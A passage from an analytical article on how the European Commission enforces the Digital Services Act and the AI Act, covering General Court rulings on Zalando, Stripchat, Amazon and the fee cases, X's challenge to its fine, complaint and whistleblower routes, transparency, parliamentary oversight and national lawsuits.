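The researchers and civil-society groups who urged early use of the AI powers wrote to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen. Soares reports that they argued the credibility of the whole system depended on using penalties where appropriate. Touzet told Soares that they wanted this view on record before the first decisions, so that it would not seem like criticism after the fact. She advised concentrating on a few companies because she estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

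The Commission prefers to begin with talks. tportal reports that Delescluse's unit was already in discussions with most providers of the most advanced models, and that he described formal requests as a further step, to be used when necessary and appropriate. Talks suit a small unit because a cooperative company can explain its tests in an afternoon, while a formal case may take years. But the public cannot tell whether the talks are productive or the company is revealing nothing.

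The Commission sent the formal requests, the mildest of its powers, only 22 days after those powers began. By October it still faced criticism inside the EU over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules, despite American opposition to international AI regulation. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the current US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

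A small team also has to choose which risks to examine. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Dagens PS against devoting all resources to cybersecurity and loss of control because those subjects make headlines. The Commission could reconcile this with Touzet's advice by concentrating on a few companies and examining a wide range of risks in their models. But experts in cyberattacks cannot easily take over work on discrimination or biological weapons, so covering more risks would require more people. Money for the proposed posts depends on the member states and the European Parliament, which decide the EU budget together.

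## Who can check the Commission?

EU law protects companies against wrong decisions by the Commission much better than it protects the public against the Commission's inaction. If the Commission fines Meta over scam advertisements, Meta can ask the EU courts to cancel the fine. But someone who lost their savings to one of those advertisements has almost no way to revive the case if the Commission drops it.

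### How companies challenge a decision

A company can challenge a Commission decision by bringing an action for annulment before the General Court, which can cancel the decision if it breaches EU law. The losing side has two months and ten days to appeal to the Court of Justice, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025). That appeal covers only points of law, so a company usually has one chance to dispute the facts. Under both the DSA and the AI Act, the judges can also change the amount of a fine.

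The General Court has now ruled in several DSA cases:

| Challenge | Ruling | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Zalando, against its designation as a very large platform | Dismissed, 3 September 2025 | Zalando appealed |
| Meta and TikTok, against their 2023 supervisory fees | Fee decisions annulled, 10 September 2025 | The Commission appealed |
| Amazon, against its designation | Dismissed, 19 November 2025 | Amazon appealed, and the Commission cross-appealed |
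| Stripchat, against its designation | Dismissed, 14 October 2026 | Appeal possible until late December |

The law professor Steve Peers, who keeps a running list of EU cases on the DSA, recorded the first three sets of appeals as pending in February 2026. The challenges by Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos to their designations were also undecided then.

These rulings cover which companies have the extra duties and who pays for supervision. None concerns a finding that a company mishandled systemic risk under the DSA, so the courts have not yet reviewed the Commission's most disputed judgements.

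### Disputes over user numbers

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets other traders sell on its site. Only the traders' part counts as an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all of the site's 83 million monthly users, while Zalando estimated that the traders' part had about 30 million, based on the traders' share of sales.

The General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the traders' listings. Zalando and outside traders sold some products on the same page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando's method, which relied on sales, also failed to count people who looked at a trader's listing without buying anything.

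Stripchat's case was closer. Its owner, Technius, reported about 31 million monthly users after deducting 49% for people who left the site after viewing one page. The Commission rejected the deduction because it thought the underlying count already left out most of those people, and arrived at about 62 million, above the 45 million threshold. In August 2024, after the designation, Technius recalculated the figure for the same period as about 37 million.

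The judges held that the later figure did not matter, as Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains. They assess a decision on the data the Commission had at the time, which here was December 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification*. They also refused to consider Google Trends data that Technius had not used during the original procedure. They found ten working days long enough to reply, since platforms should already have their user numbers ready.

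Stripchat may therefore have had the extra duties for a time even though it was too small for them. The Commission had relied on numbers that the company supplied, and it has since ended the designation. Companies are better off giving the Commission all their evidence at the start, because the court may not accept it later.

### Amazon's attack on the law itself

Amazon argued that the special rules for very large platforms violated its rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Among other things, it claimed that online shops pose no systemic risk and that the duties were too expensive.

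The General Court accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, because they can be costly and require complex technical work, but found the interference justified. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025), the EU's lawmakers had "broad discretion" and made no manifest error in thinking that large marketplaces could spread illegal content or harm consumers. Investigators later found unsafe chargers and toys on Temu and AliExpress, which weakens Amazon's argument about shops.

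Amazon also objected to having to offer product recommendations that do not rely on profiling. The judges agreed that this requirement limited its freedom of expression but found the limit proportionate, because Amazon could keep its usual recommendations as long as it offered one alternative. Peers notes that the judges relied on European human rights case law, which allows more interference with commercial speech than with political speech.

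The ruling is therefore less useful to the Commission than it may seem. A platform that claimed the Commission had pushed it to suppress lawful political posts could ask for the stronger protection. The court also decided Amazon's case by deferring to the broad discretion of the lawmakers who wrote the DSA, and judges may look more closely when the Commission finds one company's risk assessment inadequate.

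Amazon won a temporary order that let it delay publishing its advertising archive, but the Court of Justice overturned the order on the Commission's appeal. Similar requests by the owners of Pornhub and XVideos failed. So far, companies have had to comply with these duties while their cases continue.

The Parliament and the Council supported the Commission in the Amazon case, according to Global Freedom of Expression (2026), a Columbia University project that analyses court rulings. This is unsurprising, because Amazon was challenging a law they had adopted. A German e-commerce association supported Amazon.

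### The fee cases that the Commission lost

In September 2025 the European Union's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the 2023 supervisory fees for Meta and TikTok. The Commission had calculated the fees using a common method for counting each platform's users, which it attached to each company's fee decision. The court found that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, which is a general rule that supplements a law.

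The Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act before it takes effect, but they cannot veto a fee decision addressed to Meta. By using a fee decision instead of a delegated act, the Commission avoided a political check, whether or not it intended to.

Meta and TikTok gained little money from winning their challenges to the Commission's fee decisions. The judges found no error in the companies' obligation to pay, and kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final so that the Commission could correct its procedure. The Commission could do this by adopting a new delegated act on fees or amending the existing one, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

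The Commission can apparently assess user numbers case by case, but it has to put a common formula for everyone through the proper procedure. This distinction would explain why the judges in the Stripchat ruling accepted that the Commission had no general method for counting users when it designates platforms. In that case, it was judging one company's own figures.

Meta, TikTok and Google have also challenged their 2024 supervisory fees, and Technius filed its own case in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees to Stripchat* (2026).

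The General Court also ruled against the Commission under the DMA in June 2026, when it annulled Meta's designation as a "gatekeeper" (a company with the strictest duties under that law), but only for its Marketplace service, according to Agence Europe's *DMA* (2026). Meta had also challenged the designation for Messenger (Bellissens, *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*, 2026). These partial defeats suggest that the judges examine the Commission's work in some detail and do not simply defer to it.

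### The first challenge to a DSA fine

The case over X's €120 million fine will be a more important test. On 16 February 2026, X's Dublin company and X Holdings filed one action, X.AI Holdings filed a second and Musk filed a third, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* (2026). The judges could therefore decide that the Commission was wrong to hold Musk personally liable and still uphold the fine against the companies.

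The US Justice Department wants to support the applicants. Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* quotes a senior department official accusing the Commission of pursuing American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That description fits X poorly, because X has an EU headquarters in Ireland and around 100 million EU users. The objection is stronger for the American parent companies and Musk.

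The US State Department also acted outside the courts, announcing sanctions on five people, including former commissioner Thierry Breton, a few weeks after the fine. In court, the Commission can at least answer the accusation before a judge decides.

In the cases decided so far, the General Court gave its judgment 22 to 34 months after the Commission's decision. At that pace, X would get its judgment between October 2027 and October 2028, and an appeal could follow. Meanwhile, X has relabelled its badge "premium", and the Commission has accepted X's plan to fix the other breaches. If X wins, it may get its money back long after it has changed the product.

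CNA's *AliExpress hit with US$629 million EU fine* reports that AliExpress also said it would appeal its €550 million fine. The fine covers both the company's risk assessment and its measures against the risk, so an appeal would let judges examine how much care Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require.

### Why users can rarely force the Commission to act

If the Commission never opens a case, there is no act to challenge in an action for annulment. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows an action for failure to act, but private parties can use it only when an institution has failed to address an act to them. A user who wants the Commission to fine TikTok is asking for a decision addressed to TikTok, so the claim is likely to be inadmissible.

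Users face a similar obstacle if the Commission closes a case by accepting weak commitments from, say, TikTok. That decision is an act, but under Article 263 of the same treaty a person can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually. A parent whose child uses the app would find it hard to show individual concern, because millions of other parents are in the same position. A rights group does not overcome this difficulty just by representing many of them.

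Governments and the Parliament can sue the Commission for inaction without showing that the matter affects them individually, but they would still have to show that the Commission had a duty to act. Under Article 66 of the DSA, the Commission "may" open proceedings, so a court would probably let it choose its cases unless it had broken a more specific obligation.

The Commission has more effective means against national governments than others have against it. It has sued Spain, for example, for failing to apply the DSA at national level. No institution is responsible for suing the Commission when it neglects its own enforcement duties.

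Consumer groups can take part once a company has started a case. The European consumer organisation BEUC intervened on the Commission's side against Amazon (BEUC, 2025). Intervening let it help defend an existing decision but gave it no way to demand a new one.

### What a complaint under the DSA can achieve

Under Article 53 of the DSA, users and organisations acting for them can complain to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country. The coordinator assesses the complaint and can pass it to the coordinator in the country where the platform is established. If the complaint concerns systemic risk on a very large platform, neither coordinator can decide it, but they can ask the Commission to look into it.

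This route depends on a working coordinator. Poland only gave its coordinator the power to fine platforms in September 2026, more than two and a half years late. Until then, Polish users could write to the Commission but lacked the full national route the law provides for.

A complaint can still have a large effect if it contains good evidence. The Commission investigated Temu after complaints from BEUC and 17 of its national members, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulators Are Coming For Marketplaces* (2026). That case ended in a fine. The Commission also drew on complaints from national coordinators in its findings on scam advertisements on Meta's platforms.

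These successes came from organisations that could test products or collect many similar reports. One teenager who complains that a video feed is making her ill has much less evidence to offer, even if she is right. A complaint also does not set a deadline for the Commission, so the complainant may wait years without learning whether officials are working on the case or have put it aside.

### Who can complain about an AI model

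The AI Office has three reporting channels, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. The Future of Life Institute has suggested a fourth route through national authorities:

| Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, under Article 85 | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Companies that build on a model, under Article 89(2) | The model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
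| Insiders, such as engineers and contractors | Model providers, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes |
| Possibly anyone, through a national authority | Models, on a disputed reading of Article 85 | Depends on the authority |

The public complaints channel does not cover the duties of model providers. A user could complain that ChatGPT breaks the rules for AI systems, but not that OpenAI failed to test whether the underlying model could help with biological weapons, even though that failure might be far more dangerous.

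Companies that build products on a model must explain why they qualify to complain, make a reasoned case and sign the form. They receive technical documentation from the provider, so they can tell when it is missing or wrong. But they are less likely to know how the provider tested for dangerous capabilities. A small firm may also hesitate to accuse the supplier its whole product depends on, especially when it must give its name.

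**Whistleblowers** could fill the biggest gap in the AI Office's powers, which is that it cannot inspect a model provider's premises or copy its emails. An engineer who saw managers ignore a bad test result could send the evidence through a secure inbox, in any EU language, and answer officials' questions anonymously. The Office could then ask the company for the relevant documents. This depends on someone willing to take the risk, and colleagues on a small team may be able to guess who wrote an anonymous report.

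The fourth route would start with a complaint under Article 85, which lets anyone report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the "relevant" national authority and does not limit complaints to AI systems. The Future of Life Institute suggests that the relevant authority could be the one in the complainant's country, even if the breach concerns a model. The authority would have to take the complaint into account, and could ask the Commission under Article 88(2) to use its powers against the model's provider.

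The exclusion in the AI Office's complaints tool suggests that the Commission reads Article 85 more narrowly, but it does not settle the question, because the tool covers complaints to the AI Office and the proposed route begins with a national authority. Article 88(2) is a greater obstacle. It allows an authority to make a request only where it needs help with its own tasks, and national authorities mostly supervise AI systems. If a Dutch hospital used a faulty diagnostic tool built on a general-purpose model, the Dutch authority could easily explain why it needed the Commission's help. A complaint that a model might one day escape human control would have a weaker connection to the authority's work.

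Even when a request reaches it, the Commission decides whether to use its powers over the model. An alert from the scientific panel at least obliges the AI Office to make that decision within two weeks.

### The X decision that Congress published first

People who cannot sue the Commission can still criticise it if they can see what it did. The Commission initially published only a press release about its first DSA fine. In early January 2026, EU DisinfoLab, the group where Alaphilippe works, requested the full decision under EU access-to-documents rules. The US House committee released the decision that month, before the Commission had published anything beyond the press release.

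EU DisinfoLab then asked the Commission why it was still withholding the text. The Commission cited the commercial interests of companies under investigation, among other legal exceptions. Alaphilippe quotes its explanation that publication "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate with the Commission". By 30 March the Commission had still not published the decision on its website, although anyone could read the American copy.

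Some secrecy is reasonable. Fabbri reports that the Commission applies a general presumption against disclosing the evidence it collects, including its requests for information. A company that feared public disclosure of its source code or business plans would fight every request, and an early leak could help it hide evidence.

That argument is much weaker for a final decision. The Commission can black out business secrets, and it can fine companies that refuse its binding requests, so it does not rely on their goodwill to get answers. Article 80 of the DSA also requires it to publish its decisions on breaches and fines, taking confidentiality into account, but sets no deadline. An agency with stricter publication rules would therefore have an advantage here, whether or not it was independent.

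The delay in publishing the decision also hurt the Commission's case. Republicans in Congress were calling the DSA a censorship law, while the decision concerned a misleading badge, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Alaphilippe argues that publishing it early would have been the best answer to the accusation.

When asked how X had covered its fine, the Commission replied that it did not usually discuss such transactions. A company's bank details are private, but whether its fine has been secured is a basic fact about enforcement.

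These documents matter most for cases that never reach a decision. The text of the X decision let researchers check how the Commission tested an archive and counted rejected applications. If the Commission had dropped the case, there would have been no final decision to publish, and its presumption of secrecy would have covered most of the evidence.

### The Ombudsman and the Parliament

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Unlike the courts, the Ombudsman accepts complaints from people who have no personal stake in a decision, so the office is more accessible to users and rights groups. Alaphilippe mentions that the Ombudsman reprimanded the Commission in 2025, on grounds similar to the complaints about slow and opaque DSA proceedings. But the Ombudsman can only recommend and criticise, so the Commission can continue as before after a reprimand, with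 some damage to its reputation.

The European Parliament has stronger powers. Its members can question commissioners, share control over the budget, and dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. Dismissal is too drastic a response to a single delayed case, such as one against Meta, because it would also remove the commissioners for farming, health and trade.

An inquiry would be a more proportionate tool. Members of the European Parliament asked for one in November 2025, shortly before the first DSA fine. The EU treaties let the Parliament set up a committee to investigate alleged breaches of EU law or maladministration if a quarter of its members request it. Such a committee could ask for the draft decisions and internal messages that could show whether trade officials had held up a case.

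A committee of inquiry cannot examine alleged facts while they are before a court, so X's lawsuit could prevent it from examining parts of the best-known DSA case for years. It would have more freedom to investigate delayed cases that never produced a decision, which are also the cases the courts are least able to check.

Members of the Parliament also have political motives. Some want the Commission to fine American platforms sooner, while others regard the DSA as a threat to free speech. A hearing can reveal a delay, but members who use it to demand a particular outcome add to the political pressure that independence is supposed to prevent.

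### Lawsuits in national courts

Users can also sue a platform without going through the Commission. In 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, won a case against Meta in the Netherlands. According to Alaphilippe, the case gave Dutch Instagram users a feed not based on profiling, which the DSA requires. In Germany, Democracy Reporting International won access to X data to study possible manipulation of the Hungarian elections.

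Both cases involve duties in Articles 38 and 40 of the DSA, which the Commission is the only public authority allowed to enforce. Peers wrote in February 2026 that the case law had not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA against very large platforms alongside the Commission.

The wording of the DSA gives users a good argument that they can sue in national courts over duties that only the Commission supervises. Article 56 divides supervision between the Commission and the member states, but a judge who decides a dispute between a user and Meta is not supervising Meta in that sense. Article 54 lets users claim compensation for breaches of a provider's "obligations under this Regulation", with no exception for the duties reserved to the Commission. The DSA also bars national courts from contradicting the Commission's decisions, a rule that would have little purpose if those courts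 could never rule on the same conduct.

Meta could answer that Article 54 covers compensation and does not clearly allow a judge to order a change in the product. It could also argue that the DSA centralised enforcement to prevent conflicting demands, which the company would face if a Dutch judge required one design for the feed and a Belgian judge required another. National judges can reduce this risk by asking the Court of Justice how to interpret the law, though an answer takes time. The users' reading still seems stronger, at least where the Commission has not opened a case about the same conduct.

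Private lawsuits work best when a duty is specific. A judge can check whether Instagram offers a feed without profiling, and can order Meta to provide one. The Article 34 duty to assess systemic risks is much harder to enforce this way. Suppose a teenager develops an eating disorder after watching weight-loss videos, and sues because the platform never assessed that risk. She would have to show that a proper assessment would have led the company to change its feed, and that the change would have prevented her illness. She would also need internal documents, which the Commission can demand far more easily than she can.

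A successful lawsuit may also help fewer people than a Commission decision. The Dutch ruling covered users in the Netherlands, while a Commission decision against Meta would apply across the EU. Still, a rights group that wins in one country gives the Commission a working example and makes it harder for the platform to claim that the change is impossible.

The AI Act contains no compensation clause like Article 54 of the DSA, so people harmed by an AI model must rely mainly on general liability law. They would usually have to prove what went wrong inside a model they cannot examine.
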